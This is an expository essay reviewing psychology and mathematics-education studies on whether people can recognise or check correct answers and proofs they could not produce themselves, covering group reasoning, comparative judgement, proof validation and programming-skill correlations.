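Psychologists summarise results like these as "truth wins": if one member has understood the problem, the group adopts her answer, even when nobody else starts out with it. This doesn't happen for every kind of question. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) argued that it depends on demonstrability, which is how far a correct answer can be shown to be correct to someone who did not find it. They gave four conditions:

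1. The group agrees on a system of ideas, such as arithmetic or logic, for judging the answer.
2. The group has enough information to solve the problem.
3. The members who are wrong know enough about the system to recognise the right answer when someone proposes it.
4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the answer to the others.

The third condition is that the checker must have some minimum competence. Someone who can't add dollars and cents won't see why 5 cents is right, even if a friend explains it patiently. So, under the theory behind the most encouraging results, people can fail to find an answer and still know enough to recognise it, but they can't necessarily check answers in subjects they don't understand.

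The conditions also make "truth wins" partly true by definition, much as NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If a wrong answer wins, a researcher can always say that the right one wasn't demonstrable to that group. To predict whether the right answer will win, she has to find out beforehand what the members know.

### Do people follow the argument or the confident person?

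A group might adopt the right answer because the person who found it sounds confident, and not because the others have judged the solution itself. To separate the two, Trouche and colleagues first presented the argument without the person.

Forty-two students in Paris answered the three problems of the Cognitive Reflection Test. After each answer, the student read a printed justification that an earlier participant had given. In the bat-and-ball problem, the justification for the correct answer, 5 cents, was that a ball at 5 cents and a bat at $1.05 add up to $1.10 and differ by $1. The justification for 10 cents was that the bat costs $1 and the total is $1.10, so the ball has to cost 10 cents. Neither justification contained phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess".

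Students who had answered wrongly and then read a single printed argument for the right answer switched to it in 18 of 40 cases (45%). Students who had answered correctly and then read one for a wrong answer did not switch in any of 35 cases.

This is less impressive as a measure of checking. The students who had failed rejected a correct solution 55% of the time. Other students read an argument for the answer they had already given, and only one changed her mind, so those who started with the wrong answer almost never rejected a flawed argument for it. The students who resisted the flawed argument when it was new to them had already solved the problem.

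A fairer test of recognition comes from two of the later experiments in the same paper, which used a problem about three people.

Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda. Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. The question is whether any married person is looking at an unmarried one.

Most people say we can't tell whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one, because we don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes either way. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

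In one experiment, participants answered the problem and then read an argument for "yes" and an argument for "cannot be determined". Five had answered correctly, and none of them changed their minds. Of the 50 who had given the usual wrong answer, 21 switched to "yes". In the other experiment, Trouche and colleagues kept the same two arguments but asked whether a married person was looking at someone who was also married. The correct answer was now "cannot be determined", and the argument for "yes" no longer worked. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded by it.

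People therefore rejected the argument 58% of the time when it was valid and 96% of the time when it wasn't. At those rates, they would be right 69% of the time on an even mix of valid and invalid arguments. Hardly anyone in the first experiment could solve the original problem unaided, and the people in the second came from the same online pool, so most of them probably couldn't have solved it either. If people without the solver's skill judged blindly, as Socrates suggests in the *Charmides*, they should have rejected valid and invalid arguments at about the same rate.

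This is good evidence of recognition, but the samples were small and the flaw was easy to spot. The invalid argument was an answer to a different question. "Cannot be determined" was also the answer most people found natural, so in the second experiment they only had to keep it.

Confidence did little to explain who changed their minds. In a larger version with 215 participants, 166 gave the usual wrong answer. Of these, 65 (39%) switched after reading an argument for the right one, and 62 of the 65 could then justify it properly. The more confident half of those who had been wrong switched slightly more often than the less confident half (42% against 36%, a difference that could easily be chance). More than a third of them had chosen the top of the confidence scale, meaning they were as confident in their answer as in the things they were most confident about.

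To check that they hadn't picked unusually good arguments, Trouche and colleagues also drew five at random from those that successful participants had written. These five persuaded 41 of 83 people.

### What happens in conversation

Face-to-face groups did better still. Trouche and colleagues asked students in Neuchâtel to solve the problem about Linda alone and then in groups of three to five. The share of correct answers rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 groups at least one member had already found the answer, and all 11 adopted it. In five of these, a single person convinced companions who all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, nobody with the right answer was the group's most confident member. (The count leaves out one group that had a correct member but settled on "cannot be determined". It argued, quite reasonably, that "married" and "not married" might not cover widowers.)

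Three more groups reached the right answer although none of their members had started with it. This supports the suspicion that some of the gains in Moshman and Geil's groups came from members working out the answer together.

The students then worked alone on two new problems, one with the same structure and one where the answer really was "cannot be determined". Of the 55 students whose groups had succeeded, 31 solved both, which Trouche and colleagues take as a sign that people had understood the argument. But 19 of the 55 had found the answer before any discussion. Even if all 19 solved both new problems, so did 12 of the other 36, who had adopted the answer during discussion. At least a third of those 36 therefore learned something they could use again. Some of the rest may have recognised the right answer without being able to produce the next one, and some may just have gone along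 with the group.

A later study by the same research group, *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017), found that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it. It spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. This fits the result for people asked to consider 5 cents. People often don't accept a right answer presented without an argument, even when a simple test would confirm it.

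In a discussion, someone who doubts an answer can also say what bothers her, and the person defending it can respond. Someone reading a printed argument gets no response, which may be why single arguments changed the minds of only 39% to 49% of readers, while the groups almost always followed a correct member. A reviewer who reads a finished solution without discussing it has the same disadvantage.

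Mercier (2016) sees a fundamental asymmetry between producing arguments and evaluating them, and argues that reasoning gives better results when people disagree and have to evaluate each other's arguments. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* notes that discussion seems to help when people are also open-minded and share an incentive to get the answer right. Moshman warns that groups can also be less rational than their members.

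### When the wrong answer wins

Confident people do mislead others on some problems that have a provably correct answer. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the right answer when the more confident partner had it, but seven of 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer when the more confident partner was wrong. Aramovich and Larson found that the only person with the right answer might not mention it if she was unsure.

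Guessing explains some of these cases, since a person can pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question without understanding why, and then has no argument to offer. In other cases the group lacks a concept that the problem requires. Levin and Druyan gave 13-year-olds a problem that required them to distinguish ordinary speed from speed of rotation, and discussion made their answers worse. Trouche and colleagues think the arguments for the wrong answer may have been better, given what the children knew. We would expect this when Laughlin and Ellis's third condition fails, and people who check work in a field whose concepts they haven't learned may be misled in the same way.

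But Trouche and colleagues tested children who knew everything they needed to solve the problems. They gave 151 French ten-year-olds three arithmetic problems, one adapted from an old puzzle about a horse trader. In the original, a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He makes $10 on each sale, or $20 in all, but many people think he loses $10 by buying the horse back.

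On the other two problems, 14 of the 15 groups in which someone had found the right answer chose it. On the trading problem, only eight of 13 did. In four of those 13 groups, the children with the right answer were less confident on average than their companions, and only one of those four groups chose that answer. Earlier researchers had seen the same thing with adults.

The trading problem was also the easiest to solve alone. A quarter of the children solved it, compared with 7% and 13% for the other two. So the share of people who find an answer doesn't predict how easily the rest will recognise it. People may keep believing the wrong answer to the trading problem because it comes with a plausible story about a loss, while a short sum rules out 10 cents for the ball. Nobody in these experiments had tried to make the wrong arguments more persuasive.

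### Ranking answers without understanding them

Often the checker only has to decide which of two answers is better. Jones and Alcock (2014), in *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, tested how well mathematics undergraduates could do this. First-year students had 15 minutes to describe the limits, continuity and partial derivatives of an unusual function of two variables. Then 193 of them looked at pairs of their classmates' answers online and, without a marking scheme, chose the one in each pair that showed better conceptual understanding. Each student judged about 20 pairs, and a statistical model combined the choices into a ranking of 168 answers.

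Experts (mathematics lecturers and postgraduates) ranked the same answers using the same method, as did nine novices (social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus). Jones and Alcock compared the rankings using correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.86 between two groups of experts, 0.77 between the students and the experts, and 0.64 between the novices and the experts.

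The novices knew no calculus but came close to the students' result, so that result is weaker evidence that beginners can judge mathematics than it looks. The novices seem to have relied on appearance. Jones and Alcock used the size of each scanned file as a crude measure of how much the student had written, and it correlated at 0.45 with both the experts' and the novices' rankings. One novice preferred an answer for its diagrams and added, "I don't really understand the maths of it". Judging by appearance worked because longer and neater answers tended to be better in this class, but it would stop working if weak students learned to write long, tidy answers.

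These rankings also pool the choices of many people. Each answer appeared in about 29 of the students' comparisons, so individual mistakes could cancel out, but a mistake shared by most judges would not. One student complained that at least half the answers they had read wrongly called the function continuous everywhere, and worried that the classmates who wrote them would mark a correct answer wrong. The software also accidentally showed some students their own work next to a classmate's. In all 29 of these cases, the student preferred their own. Jones and Alcock left these judgements out.

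*Comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics* (2021), a review of the study, explains that judges can agree very well without measuring quality, as they would if they all ranked answers by counting words.

Ranking two answers requires less than certifying one as correct. The judge doesn't need to know how good an answer must be to pass. If one examiner gives two essays 70 and 60, and another gives them 50 and 40, they agree about which is better, even if only the first would pass both. The judge can also rely on a single visible difference and ignore the rest. And she can rank the answers correctly when both are wrong. Two students might both wrongly claim that a function is continuous everywhere, while one explains the partial derivatives better. To tell that the better answer is still wrong, the judge would have to notice the shared mistake, and comparing the answers doesn't help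 her do that.

Jones and Wheadon (2015) also found acceptable reliability and validity when students compared each other's work in pairs, but poor reliability and validity when they judged each piece separately. The comparisons used to train InstructGPT had the same advantage. They also had the same limitation, because a person who reliably picks the better of two outputs may still be unable to say whether it is good enough to use.

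## Can students judge proofs they could not write?

Education researchers use the term "proof validation" for checking the reasoning in a purported mathematical proof. It requires students to say whether the proof is correct, which the students who ranked their classmates' answers never had to do. A few researchers have asked the same students both to write proofs and to judge other people's.

Healy and Hoyles (2000), in *A Study of Proof Conceptions in Algebra*, tested about 2,450 high-attaining 14- and 15-year-olds. Only 22% wrote a complete proof of a familiar claim, that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. The proof is short. If the numbers are 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even. Only 3% proved an unfamiliar claim, that (p + q)(p − q) is a multiple of 4 whenever p and q are odd, although the proof needs little more than the first claim. Both brackets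 are even, and the product of two even numbers is always a multiple of 4.

The students were significantly better at choosing correct proofs than at constructing them, which suggests that checking is easier. But choosing a proof from a list takes less understanding than finding a fault in an argument. Suppose one of four arguments is correct. A student who notices that two of them only give examples can guess between the other two and be right half the time, without following either. She might also pick the one that looks most like a textbook proof. When she has to say what is wrong with a single argument, she can't use elimination, and appearance is an unreliable guide because an invalid argument written in algebra can look as much like a textbook proof as a valid one.

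The sample is large enough that chance should have little effect, but the averages don't show whether the students who chose correct proofs were the same ones who could write them. A much smaller study gives better evidence on this.

### Four arguments about multiples of 3

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates for about an hour each. The eight were the whole class of an introductory course on writing proofs, about a month into the course, and four were studying to become secondary school teachers. The interviewer, who also taught the course, gave each student a sheet of basic facts and asked them to prove that, for any positive integer n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Two of the eight students proved it.

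All eight then judged four attempts at the same proof, which students from an earlier year had submitted in a take-home test. In slightly condensed form, they were:

- Argument A: Suppose n² is odd and divisible by 3. Then n² = (3n + 1)² = 3n(n + 2) + 1, so n² is divisible by 3. Now suppose n² is even and a multiple of 3. Then n² = (3n)² = 3n(3n), so n is a multiple of 3.
- Argument B: Suppose n is not a multiple of 3. Then n is either 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. In the first case n² is 3(3k² + 2k) + 1, and in the second it is 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1. Neither is a multiple of 3, which is a contradiction.
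- Argument C: Let n² = 3x, where x is an integer. Then n × n = 3x, so 3 divides n.
- Argument D: Let n² be a multiple of 3. Then n = 3m for some positive integer m, so n² = 9m² = 3(3m²). This equals 3m × 3m, so m is a multiple of 3.

The theorem is true, so testing it on particular numbers can't expose a bad argument for it. The students had to check the reasoning.

Only B is a proof. A number that isn't a multiple of 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and B shows that in either case its square leaves a remainder of 1.

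Argument A contains many errors, but the most visible ones don't matter. It uses n for two different numbers, which makes n equal to 3n + 1. It treats 3n + 1 as a formula for odd numbers, though n = 1 gives 4, and it gets the algebra wrong. Selden and Selden call these errors extraneous, because even with the algebra corrected, the odd case would show only that n² is divisible by 3, which is its starting assumption. The even case reaches the right conclusion, but it starts by assuming that n is a multiple of 3 and then treats a factor of n² as a factor of n.

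C is missing a reason why 3 must divide n if 3 divides n × n, and supplying that reason would amount to proving the theorem.

D assumes in its second sentence what it is supposed to prove. Apart from a slip at the end, where m should be n², the rest is a good proof of a different claim, the converse: if n is a multiple of 3, then n² is too.

Replacing 3 with 4 throughout can show that C and D are not proofs. The theorem becomes false, since 36 is a multiple of 4 and 6 is not. But C would still read "n × n = 4x, so 4 divides n", and D's derivation of n² = 4(4m²) from n = 4m would still be correct. Neither argument looks any worse than before, so neither can have been a proof. B fails, as it should, because the square of 4k + 2 is 4(4k² + 4k + 1), a multiple of 4. This test uses only school algebra, but nothing in the arguments suggests it, so a checker would have to think of it herself.

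### From the first verdicts to the last

The students read the arguments one at a time and then reread all four together. They gave a verdict at the beginning and end of each reading. The interviewer asked them questions and answered theirs, but never told them whether an argument was a proof. The students could answer "unsure" until the final verdict.

| Argument | First verdict: proof | Not a proof | Unsure | Final verdict: proof | Not a proof |
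|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invalid) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B (valid) | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| C (invalid) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| D (invalid) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Of the 32 first verdicts, 15 were right (47%), eight were wrong and nine were "unsure". Selden and Selden describe this result as no better than chance. By the end, 26 verdicts were right (81%).

Whether that is fair depends on what we mean by chance. Three of the four arguments were invalid, so a student who called all four invalid without reading them would have scored 75%. The first verdicts were much worse than that, and the final ones only slightly better. A student who tossed a coin for every argument would have scored 50% on average. But the students were sometimes unsure, and if they had tossed a coin only in those cases, they could have expected about 61%.

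The students at first rejected invalid arguments in 10 of 24 judgements (42%), and at the end in 18 of 24 (75%). Nobody rejected the valid argument in either the first or the final verdict. Even the first verdicts therefore distinguished valid from invalid arguments to some extent, despite a total score well below 75%.

Most of the improvement came from students who had been unsure. Six of the first verdicts on invalid arguments were "unsure", and none of the final ones were. But the number of times students accepted an invalid argument fell only from eight to six. It fell from four to one on D, stayed at three on A, and rose from one to two on C. So the interviews helped students decide, usually correctly, but did little to stop them from accepting invalid arguments other than D.

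A's extraneous errors may even have helped it pass as a proof. Most students spent a long time trying to make sense of the odd case, apparently without noticing that it was irrelevant. One student, JB, spent 15 minutes on the argument. He first objected that n² = 9n² made no sense, and the interviewer suggested that the author might have meant 9m². JB had found a real error, but correcting it removed his reason for doubt, and he decided that A was a proof.

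The study had no comparison group that reread the arguments without an interviewer, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the questions and how much from extra time. The questions also came from a course instructor, who knows which steps are weak and may hint at this even if she tries not to. Few people who check solutions have that help.

### The students who had failed to write a proof

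The six students who had not proved the theorem themselves had a final detection rate of at least 67%, and none of them rejected B. All eight students together made 18 correct rejections. The two who had proved the theorem could have made at most six of these, by each rejecting all three invalid arguments, so the other six students made at least 12 out of a possible 18.

One of the six, KC, judged only one of the four arguments correctly at first, but all four by the end. At least one person in this study could therefore check, with help, a proof she had been unable to write. The final verdicts of all six count against Socrates's argument in the *Charmides*.

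The same calculation for the first verdicts gives a lower limit of only four correct rejections out of 18, which is too low for us to infer much about what these students could do before the interviewer questioned them.

All eight students correctly accepted B, but they may have trusted it because it resembled the fact sheet. The sheet explained that every positive integer has the form 3n, 3n + 1 or 3n + 2, and that a number which isn't a multiple of 3 must have one of the last two forms, which is B's first step. Students might have been more suspicious of a valid proof that took another route. Eight verdicts on one argument are also too few to establish a low false rejection rate. If a quarter of all such students would reject B, a group of eight would still all accept it about one time in ten.

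The detection rate is almost as uncertain. If the 24 judgements were independent, a result of 75% would be compatible with a true rate between about 55% and 88%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each student made three of the judgements, so they weren't independent. These results also come from only one class and four short arguments for one easy theorem.

Finding a proof didn't guarantee good judgement either. BH, one of the two students who had found one, thought the even case of A proved the converse. She had started her own attempt that way before correcting herself, and she said the author was "doing it the way I wanted to". Selden and Selden think her earlier mistake influenced how she read the argument.

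### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A detection rate counts every rejection of a flawed argument, whatever the reason. D's main fault is that it proves the converse of the theorem, and only BH and ST, the two students who had proved the theorem, pointed this out. Seven students rejected D in the end, so at least five rejected it without pointing out its main fault.

KC's reasons improved as she talked. She first accepted D. After some questions she noticed that it ended with a statement about m instead of n, thought in silence for 30 seconds and said, "I don't think that's a proof." Her reason was weak, because the wrong letter was probably a slip. The interviewer then asked where m had come from, and KC saw the real fault, which was that the argument started from n = 3m when it should have started from n² = 3m. Selden and Selden don't credit her change of mind to any particular question,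 but the question about m pointed almost directly at the faulty step.

Another student, MM, judged arguments by whether they made sense to her. She rejected C because she didn't understand its reasoning, and accepted D because "this one is the easiest for me to understand". Her test worked on C, which lacked the reasoning she was looking for, but failed on D, because its calculations are each easy to follow but prove something else.

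This feeling of understanding may be a poor guide for stronger students as well. *Validation of Mathematical Proofs* (2009), from the Assessment & Evaluation Center for Inquiry-Based Learning in Mathematics, describes interviews with 24 volunteers, mostly good students, who each judged ten arguments. Fourteen had taken an inquiry-based course and ten had not. On a scale from 1 to 5, the first group rated their understanding of valid arguments at 4.5 and of invalid ones at 4.3. The second group felt they understood the invalid arguments slightly better, with ratings of 4.4 for invalid arguments and 4.2 for valid ones.

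Both groups found the valid arguments more convincing than the invalid ones, with average ratings of 4.3 versus 3.0 in the first group and 4.0 versus 3.4 in the second. Most students also accepted the valid arguments as proofs. So they could tell the difference to some degree, but ratings of 3.0 and 3.4 still indicate a fair amount of conviction in invalid arguments. The students didn't have to write proofs in this study, so we can't tell from it whether they could have produced the ones they accepted.

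Alcock and Weber (2005) gave 13 undergraduate mathematics majors a flawed proof in real analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus. According to a summary by Weber (2008), six of the 13 students (46%) rejected the proof, but only two (15%) did so for legitimate mathematical reasons.

Rejecting this proof for a bad reason may be enough if the only goal is to keep bad proofs out, but the four students who did so might have rejected a correct proof on the same grounds. We can't measure how often students reject correct proofs by showing them a single flawed one. The sample is also tiny. If two students in 13 give a good reason, the true share among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 45%.

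### Future teachers who wrote and judged proofs

Teachers need this skill because they must judge arguments that their students invent. İmamoğlu and Yontar Toğrol (2015), in *Proof construction and evaluation practices of prospective mathematics educators*, tested final-year students at a Turkish university who were about to become mathematicians, high school teachers or teachers of years 5 to 8. In one test, 72 of them wrote proofs of four statements, and in another, about 54 judged first-year students' attempts to prove the same statements. Both tests were on paper, with no interviewer to help.

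The future mathematicians earned 78% of the available marks for writing proofs and 75% for judging them. Future high school teachers earned 56% for writing and 66% for judging, and future teachers of years 5 to 8 earned 34% and 44%. Both groups of future teachers seem to have been about ten percentage points better at judging. But anyone who correctly said that a valid argument was always true received full marks without explaining why, so guessing may account for some of that gap.

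In one question, students had to prove that if the square of a natural number is even, then the number is even. Some proved the converse instead, as D does, by showing that even numbers have even squares. The judging test included a first-year student's argument with the same fault.

| Future occupation | Proved the converse in their own attempt | Full marks for judging an argument that proved the converse |
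|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 0% | 100% |
| High school teacher | 21% | 58% |
| Teacher of years 5 to 8 | 46% | 13% |

Among the future teachers of years 5 to 8, 64% said the faulty argument proved the statement for all cases. Someone who mistakes the converse for the statement will find nothing missing from such an argument, and rereading it carefully is unlikely to help. However, these are group percentages, and İmamoğlu and Yontar Toğrol don't say how many people took both tests, so we can't tell whether the same people made both mistakes.

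Some students also rejected a valid argument. It was for the statement about even squares, and it contained a minor calculation mistake that didn't affect the result. 64% of the judges correctly said that it proved the statement. The other 36% called it false or said that it covered only some cases, sometimes because of the calculation mistake. No one wrongly rejected B, so this suggests that the result for B may not carry over to valid arguments that are less tidy.

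The hardest argument for this statement had a gap much like the one in C. It went from n² = 2k to the claim that k must be even because 2k is a perfect square. This is true, but explaining why is the essential part of the proof. Only 18% of the judges pointed out the missing explanation. Half of Selden and Selden's students rejected C at first, but they didn't have to say exactly what was missing. The faulty argument that the future teachers found easiest to judge was only a check of a few numbers, but 18% of all the judges thought it proved the statement for every case.

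So far, these students look no worse at judging proofs than at writing them. But on the second statement, that the first n odd numbers add up to n², many of them seem to have written part of the proof correctly and then failed to notice when someone else left that part out.

The usual proof is by induction. You first check the claim for n = 1, which holds because 1 = 1². You then show that if the claim is true for one number, it is also true for the next, by adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² to get (n + 1)². The claim then follows for 2, 3, 4 and every number after that.

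Two thirds of the final-year students used induction in their own attempts, and 54% of everyone who took the writing test received full marks for proving this statement. The judging test included an induction proof that left out the check for n = 1. Only 13% of the judges concluded that this made the proof invalid. Another 30% noticed the missing check but still gave the wrong verdict.

The omission matters because the second part of an induction can work for a false claim. Suppose someone claims that the first n odd numbers add up to n² + 1. If that were true for some n, adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, would give (n + 1)² + 1, so the claim would also be true for n + 1. Yet it is false for every n. Checking n = 1 would have shown that the claim was false, because the sum is 1 and the formula gives 2.

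İmamoğlu and Yontar Toğrol conclude that most of the students didn't leave out the base case in their own induction proofs but didn't consider leaving it out a major mistake. They suggest that students see the base case as trivial and the inductive step as the challenge. A student who has learned to start every induction with n = 1 can write a complete proof without knowing what that line is for. To judge someone else's proof that omits the line, she can't rely on that habit and has to know why the line is needed.

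## Do checking and producing rest on the same skill?

Many of the final-year students in Turkey seem to have written complete induction proofs and then missed a gap in someone else's. The teenagers in Healy and Hoyles's study, however, were better on average at choosing correct proofs than at writing them. These results are compatible, because the teenagers' results concern whether checking is easier on average, while the Turkish students' results concern whether the people who can check are the same people who can produce.

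The answers can differ widely, as a hypothetical class of 100 students shows. Suppose we know for certain which students can prove a theorem and which can reliably tell correct proofs of it from flawed ones.

| | Can check | Cannot check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can produce | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Cannot produce | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Twice as many of these students can check a proof as can produce one, so checking is much easier. But the abilities are also closely linked, since everyone who can produce a proof can check one. The correlation is 0.53, the highest possible with these totals. It could reach 1 only if exactly the same students succeeded at both tasks. Test scores, however, can correlate perfectly even when checking is easier for everybody. For example, the correlation is exactly 1 if every student correctly judges solutions to four more problems than she can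 solve.

Someone who oversees work she couldn't do herself has to be in the lower left cell, with the people who can check but cannot produce. A correlation doesn't measure the size of this group. If the totals stayed the same but the two abilities were unrelated, 60% of the 70 students who can't produce a proof would be able to check one, which makes 42 people instead of 30.

Many people may be able to check a solution they couldn't produce, even when checking is no easier than producing. In a class of 100, if half the students can produce a solution, half can check one and the two abilities are unrelated, 25 students can check but not produce. So equal average scores on the two tasks don't show that people can check only what they can produce.

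Lucky guesses inflate the number of students who seem able to check a proof but not produce one. If none of the 70 students who can't produce a proof can check one either, and each judges a single argument by tossing a coin, about 35 will guess correctly and be counted as able to check.

### Writing proofs and reading them

Neuhaus-Eckhardt, Sommerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Proof comprehension, proof validation, & proof construction*, asked whether students have one general skill with proofs or several. They studied how well 153 undergraduate mathematics students constructed proofs, validated proofs and understood the proofs they read.

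Simply correlating the scores on such tests can be misleading, because every score is partly luck, and luck weakens correlations. If two tests measured exactly the same skill, but luck accounted for 40% of the variation in each set of scores, the scores would correlate at only 0.6, and someone might wrongly conclude that the tests measured different skills. Neuhaus-Eckhardt and colleagues therefore used structural equation models, which treat each score as a hidden skill plus random error and estimate how closely the hidden skills are related.

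They compared five models. The simplest had one skill behind constructing, comprehending and validating proofs, and the most complex had a separate skill for each. The model that fit best had two skills, one for constructing proofs and one for both comprehending and validating them. They conclude that the two skills are highly related but separate.

The models compare students with each other, so they can show that a student who is poor at constructing proofs by the standards of her class is probably also poor at validating them, but not whether validating is easier than constructing. She might still reject most flawed proofs if the flaws are easy enough to see, or if her class is strong.

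The link between validation and comprehension suggests that checking a proof is more like reading one than writing one, which is what we would hope if we want people to check proofs they couldn't have written. But the link may exist only because both tasks, unlike construction, start from a finished proof. Students who read carefully or are used to mathematical notation could do better on both for that reason alone.

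### Knowledge that serves both tasks

Separate skills can still be closely related if they draw on the same knowledge. Sommerhoff, Kollar and Ufer (2025), in *Undergraduate students' mathematical proof skills*, looked for such knowledge among 64 first-year students. They measured six things that might help with proofs:

- conceptual knowledge, or understanding what mathematical ideas mean and how they are connected;
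- procedural knowledge, or being able to carry out standard methods;
- strategic knowledge, or knowing which approaches tend to work for which kinds of proof;
- general problem-solving ability;
- conditional reasoning, or working out what follows from "if … then" statements;
- metacognitive awareness, or noticing and directing one's own thinking.

Mathematical knowledge, especially conceptual knowledge, was crucial for both constructing and validating proofs. Sommerhoff and colleagues also thought that earlier research had underestimated strategic knowledge. After they accounted for the three kinds of mathematical knowledge, the three general abilities added no significant predictive power.

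The same researchers had already studied validation in more detail in *Proof validation aspects and cognitive student prerequisites in undergraduate mathematics* (Sommerhoff, Ufer and Kollar, 2016). They gave 66 students who had finished their first semester four arguments for one claim about whole numbers, and told them that fellow students had written the arguments. One was a correct proof, and each of the others had a different kind of fault. The students judged them as follows.

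| Argument | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| Generalises from examples | 13.6% | 86.4% |
| Contains an unjustified step | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| Has the wrong overall structure | 77.3% | 22.7% |

An argument has the wrong structure if it doesn't lead from what is given to what it should prove, like argument D in Selden and Selden's interviews. Students accepted the argument with this flaw almost as often as the correct proof. If they judged equal numbers of the two, these rates would make them right only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They did far better on the argument from examples, where the same calculation gives 84%. Two days later, students judged four arguments for another claim, with similar results.

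The students judged the four arguments correctly 59.1% of the time. Sommerhoff and colleagues describe this as significantly better than chance, which they take to be 50%. But rejecting all four arguments would have scored 75%, as it would have in Selden and Selden's study.

The reasons the students gave were worse than their verdicts. Only about 17 explained their verdict on the argument with the wrong structure, and about five of those gave the right reason for rejecting it. Some students also pointed out an error but accepted the argument anyway. Sommerhoff and colleagues suggest that these students may have thought a similar argument could still prove the claim. If so, they weren't applying the researchers' standard. A reviewer who knows she can repair an argument might make the same mistake.

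The argument with the unjustified step, which is also in Sommerhoff's doctoral thesis, shows how conceptual knowledge can help. In it, an invented student called Martin tries to prove that the product of any three consecutive integers is divisible by 3. He multiplies out a(a + 1)(a + 2) to get a³ + 3a² + 2a. He then adds the coefficients, 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, and concludes that the whole expression is divisible by 3 because 6 is.

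The claim is true, since one of any three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3. But Martin's rule is false. The coefficients of a³ + a² + a add up to 3, yet when a is 2 the expression equals 14, which is not a multiple of 3.

Martin's rule probably looks familiar because it resembles the correct rule that a number is divisible by 3 if its digits add up to a multiple of 3. The digit rule works because every power of 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, which the powers of a don't have to do. A student who knows why the digit rule works can see what is wrong with Martin's, while one who has only learned to use it may find his argument reassuring. Neither student needs to think of her own proof to judge his argument.

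### Does a checker need to be inventive?

In 2016, Sommerhoff and colleagues also tested which abilities predicted the students' verdicts. Conceptual knowledge and metacognitive awareness predicted them about equally well. Conceptual knowledge helped more with the argument with the wrong structure than with the others. Procedural knowledge, strategic knowledge and problem-solving ability were not significantly related to the verdicts.

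They argue that this makes sense because producing a proof requires generating ideas, while validating one mostly doesn't. If they are right, people who aren't inventive enough to find a proof might still be able to judge one, which would help with oversight.

The evidence for this is rather weak, though. The problem-solving test consisted of four non-mathematical tasks, so it doesn't show whether being good at mathematical problems helps people check proofs. The test of strategic knowledge had only four questions and a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean no random error. Such a short test could easily fail to detect a real connection, especially with 66 students.

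The 2025 chapter also reports different results for these abilities. Strategic knowledge seems more important than in the earlier publication, and metacognitive awareness adds nothing significant. The result for conceptual knowledge is the same in both publications, but this may not be independent confirmation. The same three people tested about the same number of first-year students each time, so the samples may overlap.

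Even so, conceptual knowledge probably matters. Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for recognising a right answer require the checker to know enough about the subject. The German results suggest that this requirement is quite demanding, because even students with a semester of university mathematics accepted many bad arguments about divisibility. Someone who lacks the concepts a proof relies on will probably be in the lower right cell of the table, unable to produce the proof or check it.

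People also check their work while they produce it, which is another reason to expect a strong link between the skills. In *Proof construction and in-process validation*, Kirsten and Greefrath analysed how 11 undergraduates constructed proofs and identified six kinds of validation activity during the process, such as reviewing and rating. Only some of this checking was effective.

A student who can't tell that a step is wrong will leave it in her own proof, so a test of proof writing is partly a test of checking. Scores on the two skills would therefore be correlated even if finding ideas and judging them were otherwise unrelated. People who can write good proofs but can't check proofs should also be rare, because they would have to get their proofs right without being able to catch their own mistakes. They could do this with familiar types of proof, as the Turkish students seem to have done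 with induction.

If checking is part of producing, practice in checking might make people better producers. Sommerhoff and colleagues suggested in 2016 that university courses, which mostly teach proof by having students construct proofs, might do better to begin with checking proofs. They hadn't tested this, and said it would need support from studies of actual teaching. A correlation between the two skills can't show that practice in one improves the other, since students who know more mathematics will do better at both however they learned them.

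### Reading programs and writing them

Research on beginning programmers provides real numbers for the table, although the tasks are only partly about checking. In a tracing task, students work out by hand what a piece of code will do, and in an explaining task, they say what the code is for. Both skills help in checking a program by reading it, because a reviewer who can't follow a program can't judge whether it is right.

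Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008), in *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, analysed the exam papers of 38 students who had completed a first semester of programming. Scores for writing code had a correlation of 0.56 with both tracing scores and explaining scores. The correlation between writing and tracing was 0.63 for code with loops, which repeat a set of instructions. Together, tracing loops and explaining accounted for 46% of the variation in writing scores. These figures exclude variation that could be predicted from scores on the exam's essay question, a rough way of removing differences in general ability.

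With so few students, the correlations are imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.75, so it is hard to tell from this exam whether the skills are moderately or very closely related.

The average marks were 48% for tracing loops, 40% for explaining and 37% for writing. These marks are at most weak evidence that reading is easier, because the students read and wrote different programs, and easier writing tasks could have reversed the order. One explaining task involved binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it, while one writing task was to generate a hip-hop nickname. The students had also done an exercise very like the nickname task in the month before the exam.

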